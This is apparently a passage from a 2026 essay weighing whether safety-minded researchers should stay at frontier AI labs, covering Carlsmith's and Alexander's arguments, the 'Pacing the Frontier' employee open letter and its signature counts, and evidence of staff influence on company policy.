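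A footnote in Carlsmith's essay contains what may be the best objection to his case. He says he feels worse about an imagined AI industry without Anthropic than about the real one, but he points out that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If its safety researchers would otherwise be strengthening OpenAI, government institutes and nonprofits, a world without Anthropic looks considerably better than one in which they vanish. One reader argued similarly that Carlsmith himself could do more as a public advocate for an international treaty to restrain all the labs.

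Working at a lab can also restrict what people say. Carlsmith negotiated terms under which he needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish freely on everything else, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects informal pressure, and says he would treat losing his public voice as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to resign or see his equity fall.

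*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published shortly after Bengio's letter, makes a more strategic argument for staying. Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development but thinks people should prepare for failing to get one. In that case, companies that take alignment seriously should use whatever lead they have over less careful rivals, perhaps two months or six, for intensive alignment research just before building superintelligence. This plan needs strong alignment teams at the leading companies. Safety-minded staff who quit would weaken it while doing little or nothing to make a pause more likely.

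Alexander's plan gives safety researchers a clear reason to stay, but it works only if the companies stop and use up their lead, and nobody can check in advance that they will. The plan also works better the further ahead the careful companies are, which gives their capabilities researchers a reason to go faster and their rivals a reason to do the same.

Bengio and Carlsmith disagree more about what one employee can change than about the danger. The track record of staff who stayed offers some evidence on this question.

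### What researchers have achieved by staying

The largest joint effort so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control, and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI research.

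The list had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub. It later passed 1,300. Signatories include Leike, Schulman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz relays an early estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed.

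| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| **Google and Google DeepMind** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's share is probably too low, because LinkedIn shows more staff than the 8,000 or so the company planned to have by the end of the year. The share would be between 4.4%, with 8,000 employees, and 7.8%, with 4,500. Anthropic's lead fits the idea that worried researchers have gathered there, but its staff also had less to fear from signing the letter because their chief executive had signed it.

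OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost at once, and the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed it on 4 August. This is fast progress for a petition, but it is less clear that the staff changed their employers' minds, because so many signatories run the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI's builders that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. A company gives up very little by supporting a letter that asks the government to solve this problem.

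The request was also modest, since the signatories wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible rather than a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the letter presents AI as a good thing in need of extra care, when experts disagree about how likely it is to destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz shares some of that frustration but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views of the risk sign the same text. Staff who stay can build such a coalition more easily than people who have left, but they have to say less to do so.

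Curi's account of OpenAI gives better evidence of influence. Staff say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is useful evidence because the source disliked the staff's influence and had no reason to flatter them.

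OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its technology. This could also be true, since researchers see the technology first and tell executives about it. That explanation fits the company's support for an auditing bill better than it fits Greg Brockman's decision to drop a political donation that researchers had criticised. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now think some regulation is inevitable and want to shape it in their favour.

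Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. At Google, Alex Turner made a detailed proposal for overseeing military work, but the company still signed its own Pentagon contract, and Turner left.

Influence of this kind depends on how hard a person is to replace. In the worked example, a lab loses 8.75 units in the first year when someone with a rare skill leaves, compared with 3.25 in the ordinary case, so its executives have more reason to listen to that person. The bidding of 2025 suggests that the people labs most fear losing are mainly capabilities researchers. A pretraining specialist who cares about safety may therefore have more influence over a lab's policies than most of its safety team, provided the executives believe the specialist might leave.
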